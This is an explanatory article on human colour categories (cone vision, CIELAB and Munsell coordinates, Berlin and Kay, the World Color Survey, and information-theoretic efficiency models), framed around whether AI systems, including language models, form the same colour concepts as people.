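# Color categories as a test of whether machines and humans form the same concepts

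## Color space, color words and the question about machines

Color naming means sorting the colors people can see into a small number of categories and giving each category a word. According to Briscoe's *Color Categorization and Categorical Perception*, a person with normal color vision can tell apart about 2 million shades. English has eleven basic color terms for them: black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, orange, pink, purple and grey. A basic color term is a short, common word that applies to things of any sort and does not name a kind of some other color, so "blue" qualifies but "sky blue" and "blond" do not. Some unwritten languages have only two or three basic color terms.

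The figure of 2 million is uncertain. *A psychophysical analysis of the discernible palette for colour names* (Lee, Vazirian and colleagues, 2024) lists estimates from a lower limit of 1.7 million up to about 10 million, depending on the light source and the method of counting. The researchers then estimated how many distinguishable colors a single name, such as pink, covers. For each of nine names, 31 people each picked three colors on a calibrated screen, making the second and third picks as different from the earlier ones as the name would allow. For each name, the researchers took the region of color space that enclosed everybody's picks and calculated how many distinguishable colors would fit inside. Pink came to nearly 100,000, green to about 160,000 and grey to fewer than 4,000. One person's pinks are probably fewer, since the region pools the picks of all 31 people, but the word clearly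 covers a great many colors that look different.

The visible spectrum is a continuous range of wavelengths, and nothing in physics marks where green ends and blue begins. Pink, brown and grey are not in the spectrum. Yet languages with no common history tend to put the boundaries between color words in similar places, which raises the question of whether a machine would put them there too.

The answer bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, a claim from AI alignment research that the world can be summarized in certain ways that a wide variety of minds will come to use as concepts. If the hypothesis is right, people who look inside an AI system can hope to find concepts they recognize. If it is wrong, the system may use categories that people have no words for.

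### Three cones, three numbers

Light reaches the eye as a mixture of wavelengths, and a full physical description would give the power at each one. In daylight, the eye reduces this mixture to three numbers, using three types of receptor cell called the long-, middle- and short-wavelength cones (L, M and S). Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, place the peak absorption of the cone pigments at about 552, 530 and 417 nanometers, which puts the L and M peaks close together.

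A cone's output depends only on the rate at which it absorbs photons, a property called univariance. A dim light at the wavelength the cone absorbs best can therefore produce the same response as a brighter light at another wavelength, so a single cone gives no information about color. The visual system detects color by comparing the responses of the three cone types. Two physically different lights look identical whenever they excite the three types equally, and such pairs are called metamers. For instance, a mixture of red and green light can match a pure yellow. An animal with different pigments would see a difference between some lights that match for us. People's color matches also differ slightly, because the lens, the yellowish pigment in front of the central retina and the cone pigments vary from person to person. Technical standards therefore use a "standard observer", a hypothetical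 person with average color matches.

*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) shows the eye's contribution to color by changing the color people saw while keeping the wavelength of the light the same. The researchers mapped the cones in a small patch of each subject's retina and aimed tiny doses of laser light at chosen cells. A laser that normally looks green produced hues from orange through yellow to blue-green, depending on which cones it hit. No ordinary light excites M cones alone, because their sensitivity overlaps completely with that of the other two types. When the researchers aimed only at M cones, subjects reported a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen, and they had to dilute it with white before it matched the purest ordinary light of a similar hue. The color changed even though, by the researchers'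 best estimate, two-thirds of the light the cones captured went to neighboring cells.

### From paint chips to coordinates

Three cone types give color three dimensions, usually described as hue, lightness and saturation. Hue changes around a color wheel, lightness runs from black to white, and saturation is how vivid a color is compared with a grey of the same lightness. Color words do not divide colors along any one of these dimensions alone. In Lee and colleagues' data, brown covers all the hues of orange and differs from it mainly in being darker and less vivid. Pink extends much further toward blue than red does, so "pale red" is a poor definition of pink.

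The Munsell system, which the American painter Albert Munsell devised in the early twentieth century, codes each color on these dimensions, which it calls hue, value and chroma. The Public Domain Review's *Atlas of the Munsell Color System (1915)* gives the example of vermilion, whose code, 5R4/10, means the fifth step of the red scale, value 4 and chroma 10. Research on color naming relies on a standard set of 330 Munsell chips. In *World Color Survey*, Kay and Cook describe a grid of forty equally spaced hues across and eight levels of lightness down, with each chip at the highest saturation available for its position, plus ten chips that run from white through grey to black.

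The grid is well established because the World Color Survey (WCS) used it to collect color names from speakers of 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers per language. Fieldworkers showed each speaker the 330 chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and asked for a short name for each. They then showed the whole palette and asked for the best example of each term, which researchers call its focal color. The survey sought people who spoke only one language where possible (Kay and Regier, 2003). The answers show where each speaker applies each word on the grid, and a machine can fill in the same map.

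The grid samples the vivid outer surface of color space but, apart from the greys, omits the duller interior, where much of what people see is found. Briscoe reports that the psychologists Debi Roberson and Richard Hanley object that such saturated chips may make languages look more alike than they are. Any comparison between machines and the survey may have the same bias.

To compare colors by calculation, researchers want coordinates in which distance stands for visible difference. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for light and color, had published a three-coordinate system in 1931, known as XYZ. It came from experiments in which people adjusted red, green and blue lights until the mixture matched a test light. According to CIE's *Colorimetry* (2007), equal distances in that system do not represent equally perceptible differences, and in 1976 the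 commission therefore recommended a transformed version, CIELAB. Its coordinate L* gives lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The difference between two colors is the straight-line distance:

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

Two colors of equal lightness that differ by 3 in a* and by 4 in b* are 5 units apart. Lee and colleagues took 1 unit as the smallest difference a person can see. These distances match perception only approximately, and more elaborate formulas match it better.

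Screens use another code, sRGB, which specifies a color by three numbers for red, green and blue, commonly from 0 to 255. Stokes, Anderson and colleagues proposed it on behalf of Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft in *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet* (1996) and defined it relative to the CIE's standard observer. The spacing of the numbers also roughly matches how people see brightness. In the conversion formula that Lee and colleagues used, a value halfway up the scale produces only about 21% of the full light. This leaves more of the scale for dark shades, where people notice small changes.

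CIELAB and sRGB are both based on human vision. Two lights that match for the standard observer get the same coordinates even if their spectra differ, so a program that reads only those coordinates cannot distinguish them. If the program then groups colors as people do, the agreement is partly due to how people designed the color space.

### Shades, categories, words and concepts

A color here is one particular shade, a point in color space. A color category is a set of shades that someone treats as a single kind, usually by giving them the same name. Its edges may be graded, so that only half the speakers call a shade near the border green. A color word is the label for a category. English "red" and French "rouge" are different words for much the same category. Many languages have a single word for green and blue, which researchers translate as "grue", but their speakers can still see that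 a leaf and the sky differ in color.

A color concept is harder to define. Roughly, it is whatever in a mind enables it to recognize members of the category and think about them as a kind. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it depends on having a word. According to Briscoe, strong universalists hold that the concepts behind the basic terms are unlearned and shared by everyone, whatever their language, while strong relativists hold that the words are the main vehicle of the categories. Both camps have since adopted more moderate positions. When testing a machine, one right answer proves very little. A program that returns "red" for the code 255, 0, 0 has used the word correctly, but to find out what category goes with the word, an experimenter has to test the program on the whole grid. Even that doesn't show what inside the program produces the answers.

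### Counting information in bits

Much of the research on color naming measures how much a word reveals about a color, and the measure is mutual information: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Take four chips, light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue, and suppose a speaker is equally likely to mean any of them. A listener needs two yes-or-no questions to find the right one, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the speaker says "red", two chips remain and one question is enough. The word has removed 1 bit. In symbols, with C for the color, W for the word and H for uncertainty,

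I(C;W) = H(C) − H(C|W) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

A separate word for each chip would convey the full 2 bits, and one word for all four would convey nothing. Uneven categories convey less than even ones. Using one word for light red and another for the remaining three chips conveys about 0.81 bits. If the speaker with two even categories uses the wrong word a quarter of the time, even less information gets through, only about 0.19 bits.

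On the real grid, identifying one of 330 equally likely chips takes about 8.4 bits, and eleven words can supply at most 3.5. *Evolution and compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) measures the complexity of a naming system by the mutual information between a speaker's meanings and words, as part of a theory that languages compress color efficiently. However, two systems can be equally complex by this measure and have no category in common. A language with one word for light red and dark blue, and another for dark red and light blue, also scores exactly 1 bit.

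### What it would mean for a machine to agree

The machines are mostly neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large number of values that training adjusts by repeated correction. A language model is a network trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text, and many are then trained further to follow instructions. A vision network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and produces an output such as a label or description. Some language models now accept images too, so Imel and Zaslavsky could present a chip to certain models either as sRGB numbers in a sentence or as a colored square.

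Such networks represent a word or an image as an embedding, a long list of numbers. Words or images that the network treats alike generally have similar embeddings. A researcher can therefore measure how far the embedding of "red" is from that of "orange" or "green" and compare the pattern of distances with the pattern in CIELAB.

A machine might match people by giving colors the same names. To test this, an experimenter can present the 330 chips, ask for a word for each and compare the resulting map with that of English speakers, as Imel and Zaslavsky did with 39 language models. The machine might instead match in its internal distances, with colors that look similar to us lying close together in its embeddings. Measuring these distances requires no naming, and Imel and Zaslavsky cite earlier studies that recovered human-like color representations from inside language models. Or the machine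 might tend to form the same categories when nobody supplies any. To test that, the experimenter withholds the familiar color words, lets the machine group the shades and checks where the borders fall.

A system can succeed in one of these respects without succeeding in the others. A lookup table of color codes and names would name colors very well but have no internal distances worth measuring. Distances in CIELAB resemble ours because its designers made them so, but it contains no boundary between green and blue or anywhere else. The tendency to form categories is the most relevant of the three to the natural abstraction hypothesis and the hardest to test cleanly.

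When a machine's color categories agree with human ones, it is hard to know where the agreement came from. A language model that calls 255, 0, 0 "red" after reading countless web pages that pair color codes with English names shows inherited agreement, because it absorbed the category from human data. Agreement is independent when a machine reaches it without ever having seen human categories. Kay and Cook describe a simulation that comes close, in which artificial agents began with no color categories and developed a common naming system by interacting. The resulting systems matched the WCS data well. But the simulation's designers had given the agents the human pattern of just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in hue that people can detect in each part of the spectrum, so the categories still depended partly on human color vision, though not on human language.

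Experiments on language models can be harder to classify. In a second study, Imel and Zaslavsky gave four models made-up words for color chips, which they described only as items with "features", never as colors. They had each model learn from the labels produced in an earlier round. They argue that the orderly categories that emerged reflect a bias in the models and go beyond mimicry of training data. They also say that the origin of this bias is unclear, and all four models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

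## What is universal in human color naming

The claim that color naming is universal can mean that all languages draw their color categories from one fixed inventory, that their speakers pick the same focal colors, that the boundaries between categories fall in the same places, or that languages gain color terms in a fixed order. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, speakers of two languages might choose the same color chip as the best example of red and still disagree about where red ends.

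### Berlin and Kay's study

In the 1950s, anthropologists commonly taught that each culture divides the spectrum in its own arbitrary way. Paul Kay had learned this as a graduate student, so he expected to have trouble with the color words when he went to Tahiti in 1959. According to Nautilus' *Why Red Means Red in Almost Every Language*, he had very little. Tahitian had fewer color terms than English, and one of them, *ninamu*, covered both green and blue, but most matched categories he already knew. The anthropologist Brent Berlin had found the same categories, including the combined green and blue, in Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico with no historical link to Tahitian.

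For *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Berlin and Kay tested speakers of 20 languages and took descriptions of 78 more from the literature, as Hardin (1998) explains in *Basic Color Terms and Basic Color Categories*. A basic term had to be a single word of general use. It also had to be salient, meaning that speakers produce it readily, most have it in their vocabulary, and they largely agree on how to use it.

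Kay and Cook describe the procedure. The researchers first questioned each speaker, with no colors in view, to establish which color terms were basic. Then they laid clear acetate over a palette of 329 chips. For each basic term, the speaker used a grease pencil to mark every chip the term could apply to and the best example.

The best examples fell within narrow areas of the palette, whatever the language. The boundaries were much less reliable. Berlin and Kay concluded that every language takes its basic terms from eleven categories, the ones English has words for, and that languages gain them in this order:

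black and white → red → green or yellow → the other of those two → blue → brown → purple, pink, orange and grey

The last four can be added in any order. Under this sequence, a language with a word for blue should also have words for black, white, red, green and yellow. This prediction is strong because the sequence allows only 22 of the 2,048 possible combinations of the eleven categories.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work with the Dani of New Guinea soon changed how Berlin and Kay thought about the sequence. Dani has two basic terms, *mili* for dark and cool colors and *mola* for light and warm ones, which together cover all of color space. Kay told Hardin that he and Berlin had pictured the categories as light bulbs that come on one after another. After Rosch's results, they instead pictured a single space that languages divide again and again.

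In 1978 Kay and Chad McDaniel worked this idea out with fuzzy sets, in which a color can belong to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. Their six primary categories were black, white, red, yellow, green and blue, which the nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering had treated as elementary. Languages with few terms have composite categories, which *Why GRUE?* defines as fuzzy unions of primary ones. A color's degree of membership in "grue", for instance, is the higher of its memberships in green and blue. Languages with many terms add derived categories such as orange, where red and yellow overlap. Hardin doubts this account of orange. If it were right, the best orange should be an example of both red and yellow, but in naming experiments by the vision scientist Robert Boynton, people never called the same chip "red" on one occasion and "yellow" on another.

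### Objections to the study

The sample was weak, and *Resolving the question of color naming universals* (Kay and Regier, 2003) lists the faults that critics had found in it. Seventeen of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, and most had only one speaker in the study. All the speakers knew English and were interviewed in the San Francisco Bay Area. The agreement between languages might therefore have come from contact between industrial societies or from the speakers' knowledge of English.

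It is reasonable to worry that a bilingual's color naming in one language is influenced by the other. People who speak only Tsimane', a language of Bolivia, tend to use one word for green and blue. *Color naming in Tsimane’–Spanish bilinguals* reports that bilinguals picked similar color chips in their two languages for five of seven colors, including green, which may mean that one language had influenced the other.

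Berlin and Kay had also judged the clusters by eye, and people readily see clusters in points scattered at random. The anthropologist John Lucy made a stronger objection, which Kay and Cook quote: when a category turns up, "it is really the investigator who decides which 'color' it will count as".

A more basic objection is that some cultures may not treat color as a subject of its own. In *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms* (2001), Stephen Levinson reports that the language of Rossel Island, in Papua New Guinea, has no word for "color". People usually ask about a thing's color by saying "Its body, what is it like?", which could equally be a question about size or taste. The words for red and white are the names of a red parrot and a white cockatoo, each said twice. Most of the color grid went unnamed, even counting phrases that people made up on the spot. Speakers agreed about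 pure black and pure white but about little else, and the area one person gave to a term could be eight times another's.

Levinson argues that languages like this one have not yet developed a full set of color words, and that such sets develop slowly from names for objects and words for brightness. He does find some of the familiar pattern, since the words for white, black and red are the best established grammatically. But the case contradicts the assumption that every language has a few basic terms that together cover all colors. Kay and Luisa Maffi responded in 1999 by adding to the theory a second path of development, in which a language starts with words for only part of color space and adds words for the rest later.

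### The World Color Survey

Berlin, Kay and the linguist William Merrifield planned the World Color Survey to address the criticisms of the 1969 study. The survey covered 110 languages from 45 families. Missionary linguists from what is now SIL International collected the answers where the speakers lived, and were told to find at least 25 speakers per language. According to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, the survey ran from 1976 to 1980, and the data have been public since 2003.

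The survey also began with the naming task, whereas Berlin and Kay had settled on a list of basic terms before the speaker saw any chips. The fieldworker then identified the basic terms from the answers, so the researchers' expectations had less influence on the naming data.

The survey largely addressed the complaints about the choice of languages, the place of testing and the number of speakers, but it did less about the objection that color may not be a separate subject. According to Kay and Cook, the instructions defined basic terms as the fewest simple words that would let a person name every color, which assumes that such words exist. The chips also differ only in color, so a word that means both "green" and "fresh" will look like a pure color word when somebody applies it to a chip.

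### Kay and Regier's test

Kay and Regier used the survey data to replace judgment by eye with a calculation. They first reduced each color term to a single point. For each speaker, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of all the chips the speaker had given that name. They then averaged these centers across the speakers of the language and moved the result to the most similar chip on the grid.

They then measured how far apart the languages were. For every term in one language, they found the nearest term in another language and recorded the distance between the two points. The dispersion, D, is the sum of these distances over all the terms and all the pairs of languages:

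D = Σ(l, l\*) Σ(c in l) min(c\* in l\*) distance(c, c\*)

Here l and l\* are two languages, c is a term in the first, and c\* is a term in the second. A low D means that the terms cluster tightly. The two languages need not have the same number of terms. If one has a single word for green and blue ("grue") and the other has a separate word for each, D includes the distance from the grue term to the nearer of the two.

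A low D would not prove much by itself, because any workable naming system spreads its terms over color space, so the terms of two unrelated systems will often be fairly close by accident. To find out how low D would be by chance, Kay and Regier rotated each language's centers around the hue circle, using one random angle for all the terms in a language and a separate random angle for each language. This removed any alignment between languages but kept the arrangement of terms within each one. They then moved the rotated centers back to the grid and recalculated D, and repeated this 1,000 times.

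The real D was lower than all 1,000 random values. If the position of a language's terms on the hue circle were arbitrary, this would happen only about once in a thousand tries, hence the reported P < 0.001. A second test compared the survey with Berlin and Kay's 20 languages and gave the same result, even without the three unwritten languages in that group. Industrialization is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement.

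The test covers only the centers of categories, not their boundaries. Black, white and grey lie on or near the axis of rotation and hardly move, so the result depends on the other colors. A small P value shows that the alignment is very unlikely to be chance, but not that it is close. To give a better idea of its strength, Kay and Regier also counted how many individual speakers' centers fell on each chip. The eleven chips at the centers of the English terms averaged 153, and the other 319 chips averaged 61. Speakers clearly favored the English positions, but by these averages only about 8% of all the centers landed exactly on them.

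### Focal colors

In *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, Regier, Kay and Cook (2005) examined which chips the survey's speakers chose as the best examples of their color terms. Speakers chose the whitest and blackest chips about 2,000 times each. Elsewhere on the grid, the choices peaked at a yellow (752), a red (668), a green (351) and a blue (253), all close to the best examples that an English speaker had given Berlin and Kay.

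The study also responded to a rival theory by the psychologists Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff, who had proposed that a culture first draws category boundaries where they are useful, and that the best example is merely the middle of the resulting category. If so, best examples should cluster no more tightly across languages than category centers do. Regier and colleagues measured how far each survey language was from Berlin and Kay's languages, first using centers and then using best examples. The distances between best examples were about 12% smaller than those between centers.

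The best examples of color terms, or focal colors, may depend on the categories even if they are not simply the midpoints. Abbott, Griffiths and Regier (2016), in *Focal colors across languages are representative members of color categories*, predicted the best examples in 112 languages well from the full range of color chips each term covered. Their statistical model selected the color that best represents each category, which need not be the one in the middle. So shared focal colors might produce similar categories across languages, or the reverse.

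The agreement is also mostly between averages. Jameson (2005), in *Culture and Cognition*, collects evidence that people with normal vision differ considerably over, for example, which green contains no trace of blue or yellow. Briscoe reports that in a group of about 300 people, the choices for this pure green spread over nearly 30% of the hue circle. Kay and Cook note that the average best examples differ slightly between languages, and that speakers of a single language differ far more from one another.

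### Recurring patterns among speakers

Averaging the speakers of one language may hide how much they differ, so Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown analyzed the survey's 2,367 speakers individually in *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity* (2009). They found that the speakers' naming systems fall into between three and six types, which they call motifs. Each motif uses some subset of the same eleven categories. The motifs recur around the world in unrelated languages, and most languages include speakers of several. A speaker may therefore name colors more like someone on another continent than like a neighbor.

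This weakens both the idea that each culture has a single color system and the idea that biology gives everyone the same one. A small set of color systems recurs, and a speaker's language only partly determines which of them the speaker uses.

The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, are an extreme case. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hadza speakers left many color chips unnamed and agreed little on names for the rest. The familiar categories still appeared in rudimentary form when the researchers analyzed how individuals used their terms. Christoph Witzel points out in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* that the chips varied strongly in saturation. If people find vivid chips easier to name, some of the shared pattern may come from the chips. Lindsey and colleagues accept that naming was related to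 saturation but say this doesn't change their conclusions.

### Languages that seem not to fit

Most of the survey's languages have one word for green and blue, a category called grue. This fits poorly with an inventory of exactly eleven categories, because grue is not one of them and has to be treated as a composite. The evidence from grue still supports shared focal colors fairly well. Kay and Regier found a peak of category centers between English green and blue, as expected for a category that spans both, but the best examples peak at green and at blue.

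Two other composites did not fit the 1978 version of the sequence. Some languages of the Pacific Northwest join yellow with green, and Nautilus mentions Karajá, a Brazilian language that puts yellow, green and blue in one category.

Davidoff and Roberson's main example was Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic color terms. One of its boundaries runs between *wor*, which covers yellow, orange, khaki and brown, and *nol*, which covers green, blue and purple. In their explanation, as Briscoe recounts it, speakers place this boundary where tulip leaves, a favorite vegetable that is bright green when fresh and soon turns yellow, are no longer good to eat. Berinmo speakers were better at telling remembered colors apart when the colors fell on opposite sides of a Berinmo boundary, and English speakers had the same advantage at English boundaries. Among the Himba of Namibia, Roberson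 and her colleagues likewise found an advantage at Himba boundaries and none at the English boundary between green and blue.

Regier and colleagues replied with a model that predicts boundaries from best examples. It places a bell-shaped distribution in color space at each of the five Berinmo best examples and gives every chip the name of the distribution that is densest there. With the widths adjusted to fit, the model named 90% of the chips correctly. It still named 84% correctly when the researchers replaced the Berinmo best examples with the peaks from the whole survey. They concede that a model with five adjustable widths might be expected to fit reasonably well. Yaminahua, a language of Peru, is perhaps more persuasive evidence because it divides the grid in much the same way as Berinmo. Berinmo is therefore not unusual within the survey, though it looks strange compared with English.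 Kay and Cook add that later comparisons found a few languages that break the general tendencies, but critics had not put forward any of them.

Russian is also a problem because it has twelve basic color terms, so eleven is evidently not the maximum. It has separate basic terms for light blue (*goluboi*) and dark blue (*sinii*). Greek has a similar pair, and *Florence “blues” are clothed in triple basic terms* argues that the Italian spoken in Florence has three basic terms for blue. But Hardin remarks that navy and sky blue look much more alike than yellow and brown do, so the Russian division may differ in kind from the older ones.

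### The order of new terms

The idea that languages gain color terms in a fixed order has needed the most revision. In the version that Kay and his colleagues published in 2009, a language with four terms can have any of three systems, and a language with five can have any of three others. The researchers also inferred the order mainly from present-day languages. Hardin cites two kinds of evidence that it reflects how languages changed over time. Reconstructions of older languages such as proto-Mayan generally agree with the order, and in some of the surveyed languages, the people who use a new term tend to be younger.

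According to Hardin, no known language has separate basic terms for green and blue but a single basic term for both red and yellow. An experiment by the anthropologist James Boster suggests that people find some divisions more natural than others. Boster asked 27 English speakers to sort eight chips into two groups, as if their language had only two color words. Two-thirds made the Dani division, with white, yellow, orange and red in one group and green, blue, purple and black in the other.

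At later stages, the color term a language adds next seems to depend on the terms it already has. The John Templeton Foundation describes simulations by Colin Twomey, David Brainard and Joshua Plotkin, who assumed that languages divide color space efficiently. A language with terms for black, white, red, yellow, grue and pink would most probably split grue into green and blue next. One that already had green and blue but no pink would more probably add light green or orange. The first language could not exist under the 1969 sequence, in which pink appears only after blue.

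### Where the two sides stand

Universalists and relativists have also argued about whether color words change how colors look. Kay and Willett Kempton tested this in 1984 with speakers of English and of Tarahumara, a Mexican language with one word for green and blue. Each person saw three chips from around the green-blue border and chose the odd one out. English speakers tended to pick the chip with the different English name, even when the other two chips were easier to tell apart from each other. Tarahumara speakers chose by how easy the chips were to tell apart.

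In a second experiment, a sliding cover let people see only two chips at a time. The experimenter first got each person to agree that the middle chip was less green than one neighbor and less blue than the other, so that they could no longer judge it by its name. The English speakers now judged as the Tarahumara speakers did. Apparently they had seen the same colors all along and had been using the names to decide a hard question. Russian speakers tell their two blues apart more readily than English speakers do, but Briscoe reports that such effects disappear when people have to use words for something else at the same time.

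Universalists and relativists have both made concessions. According to Briscoe, leading universalists accept that color words affect memory and performance on discrimination tasks. They no longer explain the shared categories by the vividness of six special colors, and many now explain them by efficient communication. Leading relativists accept that speakers of different languages see the same colors. They deny that categories are arbitrary, and they agree that no language groups two separate areas of color space in one category while leaving out the colors between them.

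Of the four universal claims, the one about focal colors has held up best, provided that it refers to averages over many speakers. The claim that there are exactly eleven universal categories has not held up, although the same categories recur across languages far more often than chance would predict. The claim that languages add color terms in a fixed order has been weakened to a set of common orders with a few firm rules. Category boundaries tend to fall in similar places, but they vary too much between languages, and between speakers, for any single map to represent all people. Matching the boundaries of English exactly would therefore show that a machine had learned English. It would be better evidence of something shared with people in general if the machine's categories were centered where those of the survey's languages cluster.

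## Color naming as efficient compression

If languages do not draw their color categories from a fixed list, something else must lead unrelated languages to divide the grid in similar ways. The best-developed explanation is that every language has to cover an enormous number of shades with a handful of words, and a listener who hears one of those words should be able to picture roughly the right color. Some ways of dividing the shades do this much better than others, and languages that settle on the better ways will resemble one another even if they share no history.

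### Similar colors together, different colors apart

In 2007, Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal turned this idea into a score. Their principle was that a good set of categories groups similar colors and separates dissimilar ones. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, set out the formulas. The similarity of two chips falls as the CIELAB distance between them grows:

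sim(x, y) = exp(−0.001 × distance(x, y)²)

Identical colors have a similarity of 1, colors 10 units apart about 0.90, and colors 50 units apart about 0.08. Every pair of chips then adds something to the score, W. A pair in the same category adds its similarity, and a pair in different categories adds 1 minus its similarity:

W = Σ(same category) sim(x, y) + Σ(different categories) [1 − sim(x, y)]

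Pairs of colors less than about 26 units apart add more to W when they share a category, and more distant pairs add more when they do not. No naming system can get every pair right, because colors shade into one another and any boundary separates some near neighbors.

Color space is irregular. When researchers plot the 330 chips in CIELAB, the vivid reds and yellows bulge outward, while the less saturated blues and greens sink inward. In a perfectly regular space, category boundaries could fall anywhere around the hue circle with the same effect, but in this one some placements lose less information than others. Kimberly Jameson and Roy D'Andrade had already suggested that these irregularities, together with a preference for informative words, might explain the universal patterns in color naming.

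Even for three categories, there are too many ways to divide 330 chips for a computer to check them all, so Regier, Kay and Khetarpal started by sorting the chips at random into a chosen number of categories. They then took the chips one at a time and moved each to the category that raised W the most, until the system stopped changing. They did this from 20 random starts and kept the system with the highest W. For three, four, five and six categories, these systems closely resembled those of some languages in the WCS.

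Jraissati and Douven used a different search method and got nearly the same systems. But the three-category result was not very robust. Their search more often ended at a system that had yellow-green instead of red and scored only slightly lower. With eleven categories, the best system they found was strikingly unlike that of French, which has the usual eleven basic terms. Their system had no red category. It divided the colors that French speakers call *rouge* between orange and a dark purple, and it had separate categories for cyan and teal.

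W has two further limitations. It does not penalize extra words. The best W rises from 39,839 with three categories to 47,063 with six, so W cannot explain why any language would use only three. It also assigns each chip wholly to one category, although speakers of the same language often disagree about what to call a chip.

### The rotation test

Regier, Kay and Khetarpal also scored actual languages, using a test that many later studies have adopted. They slid each language's map of the grid sideways, moving every boundary by the same number of hue steps, and scored it again. The grid has forty hues, so each language has 39 shifted versions. Sliding the map changes the position of the categories but keeps their number, order and widths in hue steps. If the position were arbitrary, the original would score best of the forty about 2.5% of the time. In the 2007 study, languages generally scored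 better in their original position than when shifted.

Kay and Regier's earlier test shifted each language's color categories by a different random amount to find out whether different languages place their categories in similar parts of color space. The 2007 test compared each language only with shifted copies of itself, so a language could pass even if no other language resembled it.

Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, avoid the test because it shifts categories on the Munsell grid but scores them in CIELAB. A step of hue covers different distances in different parts of CIELAB, so shifting a category may distort it, and a poor score may partly reflect that distortion. This is a fair point, but the distortion looks limited. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, found that shifted categories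 were still highly convex. A category is convex if every color between two of its members also belongs to it, so the shifted categories had few gaps or dents.

### A speaker with an uncertain color in mind

The Information Bottleneck (IB) fills both gaps in the 2007 score. Naftali Tishby and two colleagues published it in 1999 as a general method for compressing one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, including Regier and Tishby, applied it to color words in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018).

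The model describes a single act of communication. A speaker has a color in mind, but only imprecisely. The researchers represent this belief, m, as a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) in CIELAB, centered on the actual chip c:

m(u) ∝ exp(−distance(u, c)² / 2σ²)

Here u is any chip on the grid, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The belief is strongest at c and fades with distance from c. The width σ is a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. A speaker thinking of one green therefore gives some weight to neighboring greens and almost none to red.

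The speaker then picks a word according to the naming system, or encoder, q(w|m), the probability of using word w for belief m. To estimate the encoder for a real language, the researchers used the share of speakers who gave each chip each name. If 18 of 24 speakers call a chip "grue", the estimated probability of "grue" for that chip is 0.75.

Finally, a listener hears the word and forms their own belief. The model assumes an ideal listener who knows the naming system and averages all the beliefs that could have led to the word, giving more weight to the more likely ones. The closer this average is to the speaker's belief, the better the communication. The model also needs the probability of each color coming up, which the researchers inferred from the naming data.

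Two amounts of information describe a naming system. Complexity, I(M;W), is the information that words carry about the speaker's belief. It is low when the speaker uses few words, or uses them loosely. Accuracy, I(W;U), is the information that words carry about the color itself:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

I(W;U) = Σ q(w) q(u|w) log₂ [q(u|w) / p(u)]

The first sum runs over all beliefs and words, and the second over all words and colors. Accuracy cannot exceed complexity, because a word depends on the color only through the speaker's belief.

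### Four colors and two words

Two naming systems with equal complexity can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose four equally likely colors lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4. A speaker's belief gives the true color a probability of 0.8 and splits the other 0.2 equally among its neighbors. For color 1, which has one neighbor, the belief is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). For color 2, it is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0). The beliefs for colors 3 and 4 mirror those for colors 2 and 1.

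One language has a word for colors 1 and 2 and another for colors 3 and 4. Each word is equally likely and the speaker never hesitates between them, so the complexity is 1 bit. A listener who hears the first word averages the beliefs for colors 1 and 2 and gets (0.45, 0.50, 0.05, 0). Before hearing anything, the listener's expectation was (0.225, 0.275, 0.275, 0.225). The accuracy is therefore

0.45 log₂(0.45/0.225) + 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.275) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.275) ≈ 0.76 bits.

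The other word gives the same figure by symmetry.

A second language alternates, with one word for colors 1 and 3 and another for colors 2 and 4. Its complexity is also exactly 1 bit. But the listener who hears the first word ends up with (0.40, 0.15, 0.40, 0.05), a belief with two separate peaks, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of only about 0.31 bits. The second language is less accurate because the speaker is uncertain and may confuse a color with its neighbor, which always has the other name. In the first language, this confusion usually does no harm because the neighbor usually has the same name.

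If the speaker were perfectly certain of the color, both languages would have an accuracy of 1 bit. The preference for compact categories therefore comes entirely from the assumption that some colors are easier to confuse than others, which the full model takes from CIELAB.

### The best possible trade-off

More words can raise accuracy, but they also raise complexity. The IB objective combines the two into one quantity, which an efficient system makes as small as possible:

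F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

The number β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth in bits of complexity. With β = 2, the four-color example comes out like this:

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, split into halves | 1 | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| Two words, alternating | 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| A word for each color | 2 | 1.17 | −0.34 |

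The halves strike the best balance between accuracy and complexity. The alternating words are worse than a single word for everything because they convey too little information to justify their complexity. Even a separate word for each color has an accuracy of only 1.17 bits out of a possible 2, because the speaker is unsure of the color.

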